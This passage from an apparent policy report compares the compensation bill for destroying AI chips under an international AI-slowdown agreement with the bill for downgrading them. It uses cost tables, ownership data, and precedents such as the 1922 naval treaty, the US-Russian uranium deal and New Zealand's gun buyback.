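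| B200, slow | $57,750 | $12,300 (1%) | $38,820 (7%) | $29,460 (1%) |
| B200, fast | $34,450 | $7,640 (2%) | $24,840 (12%) | $17,810 (1%) |

Compared with destroying the chips, a traffic cap cuts the compensation bill by 68–79%, and disabling half the memory cuts it by 42–49%. Removing NVLink saves 24–33% on an H100 or B200. On an A100, removing NVLink saves 12% if rents fall slowly, but costs $290 more than destruction if rents fall fast.

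Lost value makes up almost the whole bill for the two newer chips, so errors in the conversion cost barely change it, but errors in the retention ratio change it a lot. If an H100 without NVLink kept 25% of its value, the bill in the slow case would be $30,310, a saving of 16%. If it kept 60%, the bill would be $17,780, a saving of 51%.

The A100's poor result comes from the circuit-board work. If firmware could disable NVLink for the same $150 as the memory, the bill in the fast case would be $3,690 instead of $5,740, and downgrading would again be the cheaper option. Nvidia would have to write secure firmware for a chip it launched in 2020.

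The calculation also values a chip together with its share of the server. IntuitionLabs reports that used H100 cards sell for $15,000 to $28,000, and that some have sold for as little as $6,000. If a court valued only the card, at $15,000, destruction would cost $15,150, a traffic cap $3,720, the loss of half the memory $8,100 and the loss of NVLink $12,460. Downgrading would save less, but the options would rank the same, as long as the court used the same valuation method for destruction and downgrade orders.

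### Where destruction is cheaper

Small sites weaken the case for downgrading more than low chip prices do. At a site with 1,000 chips, where monitoring costs about $12,200 per chip, an H100 in the slow case would have to keep 35% of its value to justify a traffic cap and 42% to justify removing NVLink. The second figure is above the assumed 40%, so the government would do better to destroy the chip than to remove NVLink. An A100 at the same site is worth less than the cost of monitoring it. Moving the chips to a larger site would avoid most of the monitoring cost.

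The right to sell the server's ordinary memory would also favour destruction. If the memory sold for $2,500 per chip, the top of the earlier range, an A100 in the slow case would have to keep at least 35% of its value to justify a cap, compared with 6% with no salvage income. An H100 would have to keep 9%.

### The bill for the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from companies' revenue and analysts' reports. Its quarterly figures add up to about 0.9 million A100s, 4.3 million H100s and H200s, and 1.6 million B200s sold between the start of 2022 and late October 2025. The next table multiplies those numbers by the bills above, treating every H200 as an H100.

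| Fall in rent | Destruction | Traffic cap | No NVLink | Half the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $255 billion | $56 billion | $176 billion | $131 billion |
| Fast | $152 billion | $35 billion | $115 billion | $80 billion |

At Epoch AI's average prices, buyers originally paid about $178 billion for these chips, excluding servers and networks, so the estimated bills are plausible in size. They are still rough, because most of the ranges for individual chips and quarters in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the totals include chips that have since broken.

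These three groups make up less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace continued, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

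If every chip is priced like a B200, compensation for destroying them all would be about $1.1 trillion in the slow case and $680 billion in the fast one. Compensation for traffic caps would be about $240 billion and $150 billion, respectively. Destroying every chip would cost roughly as much as one year of the world's investment in AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

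An agreement might not cover every chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At B200 prices, destroying that many would cost up to $91 billion in the slow case, and capping them would cost up to $19 billion.

### Who would receive the money

Five American companies would receive most of the compensation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so payments for those chips would go to the companies they rent from.

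Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, which Google designs for itself. Until recently nobody else could buy them, so they have no ordinary market price. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays its suppliers about $11,700 for a TPU v7, or $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's customers pay about $14,600 per H100-equivalent for a B200. A government would want to base Google's compensation on what its chips cost to replace, while Google would want it based on the income they earn. Pricing the whole stock like B200s assumes that the government would accept Google's position.

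Each government would compensate the owners it gave orders to, so its bill also depends on how many of the chips are in its country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On the slow-case figures, the American government would owe about $820 billion for destroying every chip and $175 billion for capping them. The Chinese government would owe about $115 billion for destruction and $25 billion for capping.

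Ownership is less clear for individual data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that investors or developers jointly own some of the chips it attributes to technology companies, and that other chips are collateral for loans. It advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. The figures are good enough to show which groups hold most of the chips, but a compensation scheme would need its own ownership register.

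### Does rapid obsolescence make the choice trivial?

If these chips will soon be worth little anyway, it may hardly matter whether a government destroys or downgrades them. To test this, the next table shows how much downgrading one H100 would save compared with destroying it if the order came at later dates, with conversion and monitoring costs held fixed.

| Years until the order | Value, slow fall | Saved by a cap | Saved by removing NVLink | Value, fast fall | Saved by a cap | Saved by removing NVLink |
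|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35,800 | $28,100 | $11,000 | $21,300 | $16,500 | $5,200 |
| 1 | $24,600 | $19,100 | $6,500 | $8,600 | $6,300 | $100 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $12,200 | $3,100 | $2,300 | $1,300 | −$2,400 |
| 3 | $9,700 | $7,200 | $600 | $0 | – | – |

The objection holds for an ageing chip whose rent falls fast. Both bills and the saving shrink within two years. An expensive conversion stops saving money after about one year, and even a cap saves only $1,300 after two years. If rents fall slowly, a cap still saves $7,200 after three years.

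If chip prices fall quickly, waiting can also cost less than capping chips immediately. The government could let an owner use an H100 fully, under monitoring, then buy and destroy it after two years. Excluding monitoring, this would cost about $2,000 in today's money in the fast case, less than half the cost of an immediate cap. In the slow case it would cost about $13,400, compared with $7,880 for an immediate cap. Waiting works only if inspectors can rule out forbidden training during those two years.

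Monitored storage could reduce compensation because chips lose value while they are stored. An H100 stored for two years loses about $22,600 of its value in today's money in the slow case and $19,400 in the fast case. If the government owes nothing for the storage period, it can then buy the chip for $16,000 in the slow case or $2,300 in the fast case. The owner still bears the loss in value, and could argue that storage and destruction were parts of a single plan. If a court agreed, storage would save the government little or nothing.

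The sceptic's argument is weaker for the whole stock of chips than for one old chip. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year came from chips sold that year. As long as sales keep growing this fast, a government will mostly be dealing with new chips whenever it acts, even though individual chips age quickly.

Rents for older chips have also fallen more slowly than the fast case assumes. The median posted rent for a group of pre-2020 chips that Sarı tracked fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year. One of them, the V100, still had a median of $0.99. These are asking prices, and the mix of sellers changed over that time, so actual rents could have fallen faster.

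Forecasts of demand and supply have opposite implications for the rent of old chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would support that rent. But new chips are improving faster at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. This gives customers a reason to leave old chips once they can get new ones.

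An agreement could itself slow obsolescence. Scher and colleagues drafted one to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, which is much longer than any of these chips would last. If it also kept better chips off the market, the rent of an H100 might start at $1.50 an hour and fall by 5% a year instead of 20%. A cap would then save $18,300 instead of $8,600, so the choice between downgrading and destruction would matter more.

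### Idle buildings and power contracts

Destroying a chip also leaves its building, cooling and electricity connection unused. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so one B200 needs about 2.4 kilowatts of capacity. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt, the building, power equipment and cooling cost $28,800 for each B200 and $16,800 for each H100. This is about a third of the data centre's total cost, and servers and networks make up the rest.

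Some of a site's costs continue after the chips are gone. The owner may have a long lease, and many power contracts require a minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the electricity. If half of the running costs continue for five years, their present value is about $5,000 for an A100, $8,300 for an H100 and $14,100 for a B200. For an owner who built the site, this is like losing roughly half of what the building, power and cooling cost.

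For the 6.8 million chips in the earlier table, the idle capacity would cost about $63 billion, more than the $56 billion bill for capping those chips in the slow case. This cost is real even if a government doesn't have to pay it, and a downgraded chip avoids it for as long as the chip keeps running. Even one year of continued use would save about $1,200 per A100, enough to make removing NVLink cost less than destruction in the fast case, where it had cost $290 more.

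As a rough check, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt site $500 million, which is over 5% of the site's total value. Such a site could hold about 42,000 B200s, so an idle year would cost about $12,000 per chip. This figure includes income from the chips, which the destruction bill already counts, so adding the two in full would count some of the loss twice.

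Downgrading saves the most on buildings under an agreement that stops or tightly limits new chips. If owners could still buy permitted chips, a site with a working electricity connection would not stay empty for long. Such sites are valuable because, as the Carnegie Endowment found, getting electricity quickly matters more to a data centre's returns than energy prices or tax incentives. Keeping old downgraded chips there could even be a waste, because a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity.

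### If limits on use need no compensation

The bills so far include compensation for the value a downgrade removes. If courts treated downgrading as regulation, the government would owe nothing for that loss, and would pay for conversion and monitoring only if the agreement required it to. The next table compares what the government would pay per H100 in the slow case.

| Order | Government pays, if a downgrade is a seizure | Government pays, if a downgrade is regulation | Owner's uncompensated loss under regulation |
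|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | $35,950 | $35,950 | $0 |
| Traffic cap | $7,880 | $720 | $7,160 |
| No NVLink | $24,940 | $3,460 | $21,480 |
| Half the memory | $18,500 | $600 | $17,900 |

The government's bill for all 6.8 million chips would drop from $56 billion to about $5 billion for a cap, from $176 billion to $24 billion for removing NVLink, and from $131 billion to $4 billion for disabling half the memory. Destruction would still cost $255 billion.

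The total cost would not change, because owners would bear what the government no longer paid. But the government would lose its financial reason to choose a mild downgrade. Disabling half the memory would cost the government slightly less than a traffic cap, even though the owner would lose two and a half times as much.

The break-even ratio would also no longer determine which option is cheaper for the government. Downgrading would be cheaper for the government even if the chip kept none of its value, provided that conversion and monitoring cost less than buying and destroying the chip. In the fast case, removing NVLink from an A100 costs $5,740 in total, compared with $5,450 for destruction. A government that owed nothing for the lost value would pay only $2,560 for the downgrade, so it would have a reason to downgrade even though destruction costs less in total.

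Since no court has ruled on a forced downgrade, a government would have to plan for both outcomes:

Expected bill = conversion + monitoring + chance of owing compensation × lost value

With a 30% chance of having to compensate the owner, the expected cost is about $9,900 for removing NVLink from an H100 and about $2,900 for a traffic cap. The chance is probably higher for NVLink, because removing parts from a chip looks more like a seizure than limiting the traffic around it does.

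## Would owners resist downgrading less than destruction?

An owner's choice between downgrading and destruction depends partly on who pays. If courts treated destruction as a seizure requiring full compensation but a downgrade as regulation requiring none, the owner of the $35,800 H100 would lose nothing from destruction, but $7,160 from a traffic cap or $21,480 from the removal of NVLink. An owner who cared only about money would then resist the downgrade more, even though it costs less in total.

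If the government paid in full for the chip whether it ordered downgrading or destruction, the owner would break even on the chip, and its preference would depend on its other interests. No major chip owner appears to have said publicly which order it would prefer, so we have to infer their positions from what each stands to lose.

### What each party would lose

Hyperscalers have the strongest reason to keep their chips, because they need them to run AI services for their own users and customers. They can use compensation to replace a destroyed chip only if someone is selling another one. In the earlier case with strong demand and no new chips, the value of an H100 rose to about $81,900. A hyperscaler that had received $35,800 for a destroyed chip would be $46,100 short of the price of another. American law might not require the government to cover the difference, because the government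 generally doesn't have to pay for price increases that it causes. With a traffic cap, the company could keep running most models on the chips it has.

Neoclouds often owe money on their chips. Suppose a neocloud borrowed 80% of the price of a $30,000 chip, as in the earlier loan example. After one year, the chip is worth $20,600 and the neocloud owes $16,700. The table assumes that the government pays for conversion and that the chip keeps 80% of its value behind a traffic cap and 40% without NVLink.

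| Order | Chip's value plus compensation | Left after repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction, full compensation | $20,600 | $3,900 |
| Either downgrade, full compensation | $20,600 | $3,900 |
| Traffic cap, no compensation | $16,500 | −$200 |
| No NVLink, no compensation | $8,200 | −$8,500 |

Lenders would rank these options in the same order. Destruction with full payment would repay the loan early, while an uncompensated downgrade would leave them with collateral worth less than the debt. The neocloud has another reason to prefer a compensated downgrade. Compensation usually doesn't cover lost business, and a neocloud with working chips can keep its inference customers.

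AI developers may see little difference between a downgraded chip and a destroyed one. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would receive little compensation, because they rent their chips. Their main loss is the ability to train new models, which a training ban takes away whatever happens to the chips.

Suppose a developer rents an H100 for $2.74 an hour, and values an hour of training at $6 and an hour of inference at $3. It gains $3.26 an hour from training but only $0.26 from inference. After a ban, it gains nothing from a destroyed chip and at most $0.26 an hour from a downgraded one, or 8% of what it gained before. The $6 and $3 values are invented, but the difference between downgrading and destruction will be small for any developer that can easily rent inference chips elsewhere.

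That reasoning applies to one chip among many, but a developer with millions of paying users would care a great deal if governments destroyed so many chips that it could not serve them. Developers would also prefer monitored storage or monitored full use to either downgrading or destruction, because they could resume training quickly if the agreement ended.

Chip makers could profit from destruction if an agreement let them sell permitted replacements. At the B200's price of about $14,600 per H100-equivalent, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would bring in about $290 billion. Downgraded chips would compete with those sales. If the agreement stopped production, chip makers could earn more from downgrading, through firmware, retrofits and support for existing chips. Firmware limits need the manufacturer's cooperation, so Nvidia could strongly influence the choice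 between downgrading and destruction even though other companies own the chips.

Governments may want a reserve of computing power for their armed forces or for an emergency. Each would want its own downgraded chips to be easy to restore, but not its rivals', which it would want to be impossible to restore. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in declared facilities, partly so that other governments could monitor the chips more easily and disable them if a country broke the agreement. A government that wanted a secure reserve would have reason to resist gathering its chips this way, whether or not they were downgraded.

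### Warships that became aircraft carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how conversion can soften an order to destroy expensive equipment. Article II required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) not on an agreed list (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). A navy could sink a condemned ship, break it up or keep one at a time as a target. The navy had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to finish disposing of the ship.

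Under an exception in Article IX, each country could build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the usual limit of 27,000. "In order to effect economy", it could convert them from ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The converted ships counted towards the country's total carrier allowance, which was 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan. Article XIII prohibited turning any other condemned ship back into a warship.

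Conversion offered a modest saving. The US Navy expected a new carrier to cost $27.1 million and the conversion of an unfinished battlecruiser to cost $22.4 million, which is 17% less. The Navy had already spent $6.7 million on each battlecruiser, so the full cost of a converted ship was higher than that of a new one, but it could not recover that money by building a new carrier instead. The converted ship would have 16% less hangar space than a new one and would be slightly slower.

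Navies used the exception because they wanted carriers. The U.S. Navy's history of the treaty notes that countries had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to Naval Gazing (2018). Conversion saved only two of the six unfinished American battlecruisers, the two that were furthest along.

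The two American conversions also exceeded the Article IX limit, displacing about 36,000 tons each, 3,000 more than allowed. The United States relied on another clause, which let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to ships they kept. That clause was apparently meant for later rebuilding, but no country successfully challenged the American reading.

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* then helped the navy learn how to fight with carriers, and both served in the Second World War. An exception meant to save money preserved ships that became important weapons in a different role. Inference-only chips would carry a similar risk if running models became as dangerous as training them.

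### Weapons uranium that became reactor fuel

In February 1993 Russia agreed to turn 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons into fuel for American power plants. The next year, the Russian seller signed a contract with USEC, a company run by the U.S. government, that was expected to be worth about $12 billion. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, explains that the preferred material for weapons contains about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel contains 4–5%. Russian plants diluted the weapons material with uranium enriched to 1.5%. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in the two pipes carrying the ingredients and the one carrying the product.

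The programme finished in December 2013, after using up material from 20,000 warheads (Hayden 2013, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden*). For almost 20 years it supplied about half the fuel that American nuclear plants used. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion from it, of which about $13 billion went to the treasury. In 1999, the year after a financial crisis, this income made up almost 3% of the Russian government's revenue.

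OHS Online's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) gives a much lower figure of $8 billion for USEC's purchases, probably because USEC stopped paying for part of the product in the late 1990s. In reactor fuel, the natural uranium and the work of enriching it are priced separately. The 1996 American law that privatised USEC strictly limited sales of the natural uranium in the United States, so USEC could no longer pay for it. Deliveries stopped for more than six months and the programme almost collapsed. Under a settlement in March 1999, USEC paid only for enrichment and returned an equal amount of natural uranium, which Russia could sell to other Western companies.

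Russia was choosing between selling the uranium and keeping it, so the programme is weak evidence about how owners compare conversion with destruction. It is better evidence that payment can secure cooperation for two decades, as long as the price stays attractive. Russia declined to extend the programme, and its nuclear company said Russian power plants would need the remaining surplus. The Moscow Times reported that Russia saw "no need" to convert more while uranium prices were low, and that it may have kept slightly more than half its original stock.

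### Guns that owners could modify

Of these precedents, only New Zealand's gun buyback let private owners choose between surrendering their property and keeping a weaker version of it. Parliament banned many semi-automatic guns after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019. Owners could hand them in for compensation between July and December. From mid-September they could instead have an approved gunsmith permanently modify a gun, for example to reduce the number of rounds it could fire. The police paid up to NZ$300 towards the work.

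Owners chose modification for only about 5% of the guns. By 21 December they had handed in 56,250 guns, and gunsmiths had modified 2,717, according to the police minister's figures in Scoop. Another 2,874 applications were pending, which would raise the modified share to about 9% if gunsmiths completed them all. These figures are for guns, not for the roughly 33,000 owners who took part in the scheme.

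Cash probably explains much of the difference, because an owner who chose modification gave up the compensation for handing in the gun and kept a less capable one. The police had paid NZ$102 million in compensation by 20 December, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). That is roughly NZ$1,800 for each gun handed in, although the total also covered parts and magazines.

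More owners might have chosen modification if it had been available sooner. It started about two months into a five-month scheme because gunsmiths were unregulated and the police had to vet them first. The police approved 34 of the 43 gunsmiths who applied. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that the police could have introduced the option earlier. In February 2020, 1,208 modification applications were still unfinished. Some owners may also have had guns that gunsmiths could not convert.

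Owners with a special need, such as pest control, could apply to keep a banned gun unmodified. This resembles allowing full use of a chip under monitoring. By February 2020 the police had received 1,750 applications. They had approved 611, refused 117 and not yet decided the rest.

The scheme's effect on the total number of banned guns is unknown because estimates of the original number ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. Owners had surrendered or modified 61,332 by February 2020. Administration was expected to cost up to NZ$35 million, almost twice the budget of NZ$18 million. A chip agreement would avoid some of these problems if governments registered the chips before ordering conversion.

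New Zealand Police later found it hard to track semi-automatics that owners had declared converted and then sold. They also cited advice that easily available parts made the distinction between banned and permitted guns less clear. A downgraded chip could pose the same problem if its new owner could undo the change, so inspectors would need to track it through every sale.

### What the precedents imply for chips

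Conversion appealed most to owners who had a valuable use for the result. Navies wanted carriers and American power plants needed fuel, but most New Zealand gun owners took compensation instead. Chip owners would probably divide in the same way. A hyperscaler with more inference work than its chips can handle would have a use for downgraded chips. A neocloud whose main customers wanted to train models would have less use for them, and might choose cash if the government offered full value for destruction but only conversion costs for a downgrade.

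Chips lose value much faster than ships or uranium. *Saratoga* stayed in service until 1946, and stored uranium remains usable as fuel for decades. An H100 that sits idle for six months loses about 16% of its value if rents fall 20% a year, and about 30% if they fall 40% a year. A six-month interruption like the one in the uranium programme would therefore destroy much of the value that a downgrade was supposed to preserve. Owners would have good reason to distrust a promise to convert their chips later, unless they could keep using them under supervision until then.

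Owners of downgraded chips could also lobby to have them restored. If traffic caps removed 20% of the value of the 6.8 million A100s, H100s, H200s and B200s counted earlier, lifting the caps immediately would be worth about $51 billion to their owners in the slow case. Owners who had already received compensation would be paid twice for the same loss, unless the government could reclaim the money.

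Rapid ageing weakens this incentive for any given group of chips. In the slow case, lifting the cap on an H100 would be worth $7,160 at first but only about $1,900 three years later. New capped chips would renew the incentive. If chips were destroyed instead, owners would have none to restore, but manufacturers would still have a reason to lobby for permission to sell new ones.

A downgrade can also create support for an agreement. Some American politicians wanted the uranium programme to continue after 2013, partly because the United States had too little enrichment capacity of its own. Owners of inference chips might similarly defend an agreement that kept better chips off the market, because their old chips would hold their value for longer.

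Chip owners may resist more than these precedents suggest, because private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the warships and the uranium. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging gases that countries agreed to phase out in 1987. The CFC market was around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a market value of $4 trillion. Market size and share value are different measures, but Scher roughly concludes that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry, which implies much more money for lobbying.

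### Polls and company statements

American voters broadly support slowing AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, while the other two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

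Voters also seem to prefer restrictions to bans. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its survey did not ask about destroying or downgrading chips, so it suggests only that voters who want AI under control may accept a milder measure if one is available.

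Local opposition to data centres could make downgrading less popular, because downgraded chips still need electricity and buildings. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). That question was about new construction, and people may object less to a site that already exists. Safeguards may also reduce opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre that had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one with safeguards. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant 2026) reported that support for statewide bans softened when companies promised to cover electricity costs and limit environmental harm.

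Some people in the AI industry have asked for limits on themselves. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, even if that meant slower growth (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

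These statements are weak evidence about how chip owners would respond to either order, because a company can train new models more slowly without giving up any computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent their chips, so they would bear little of the direct loss. But they have money at stake in other ways. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that both were heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own while it worked on safety.

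### Control, secrecy and fear of falling behind

Compensation does little to satisfy an owner who objects to outside control. Many New Zealand gun owners were distressed at giving up property they had bought and used legally, including family heirlooms, even though the government paid them. Companies are unlikely to be sentimental about chips, but they may resent losing the right to decide how to use them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

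Other companies have accepted more supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Owners of data centres might be harder to persuade, because inspectors there could see the work of many customers.

Owners with secrets to protect may prefer destruction to downgrading, because inspectors may have to monitor a downgraded chip for the rest of its life. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. A developer that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations would have to disclose all its training code and data, although inspectors could not take storage devices out of the facility. Capping the traffic of inference chips could be less intrusive than monitoring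 fully capable chips, because inspectors would have less need to look at what the capped chips are doing.

Russia refused to let the United States dilute its weapons uranium because the uranium's exact composition was classified. Under the uranium programme, Russian workers therefore diluted it in Russia, which protected the secret and kept them employed. Governments could similarly let each country's own technicians convert its chips while foreign inspectors checked the result.

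Fear of falling behind is harder to resolve with money. In 1999, critics in the Russian parliament argued that the uranium programme weakened the country's defences and that the price was far too low. Rybachenkov, who represented the Foreign Ministry at the hearing, replied that Russia would still have about 700 metric tons of weapons uranium. Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw from the programme. This reserve probably made the programme easier to justify, but a reserve of fully capable chips would shorten the time a country needed to break an AI agreement.

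Rivalry between the United States and China creates the same difficulty. Huamani and Chan write that the White House does not want to lose its lead over China, and they list global competition and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown. Scher and colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips. Downgrading could also make each suspect that the other will secretly restore the chips it has declared. A government that feared this might accept destruction on both sides more readily than a cheaper downgrade it could not reliably verify.
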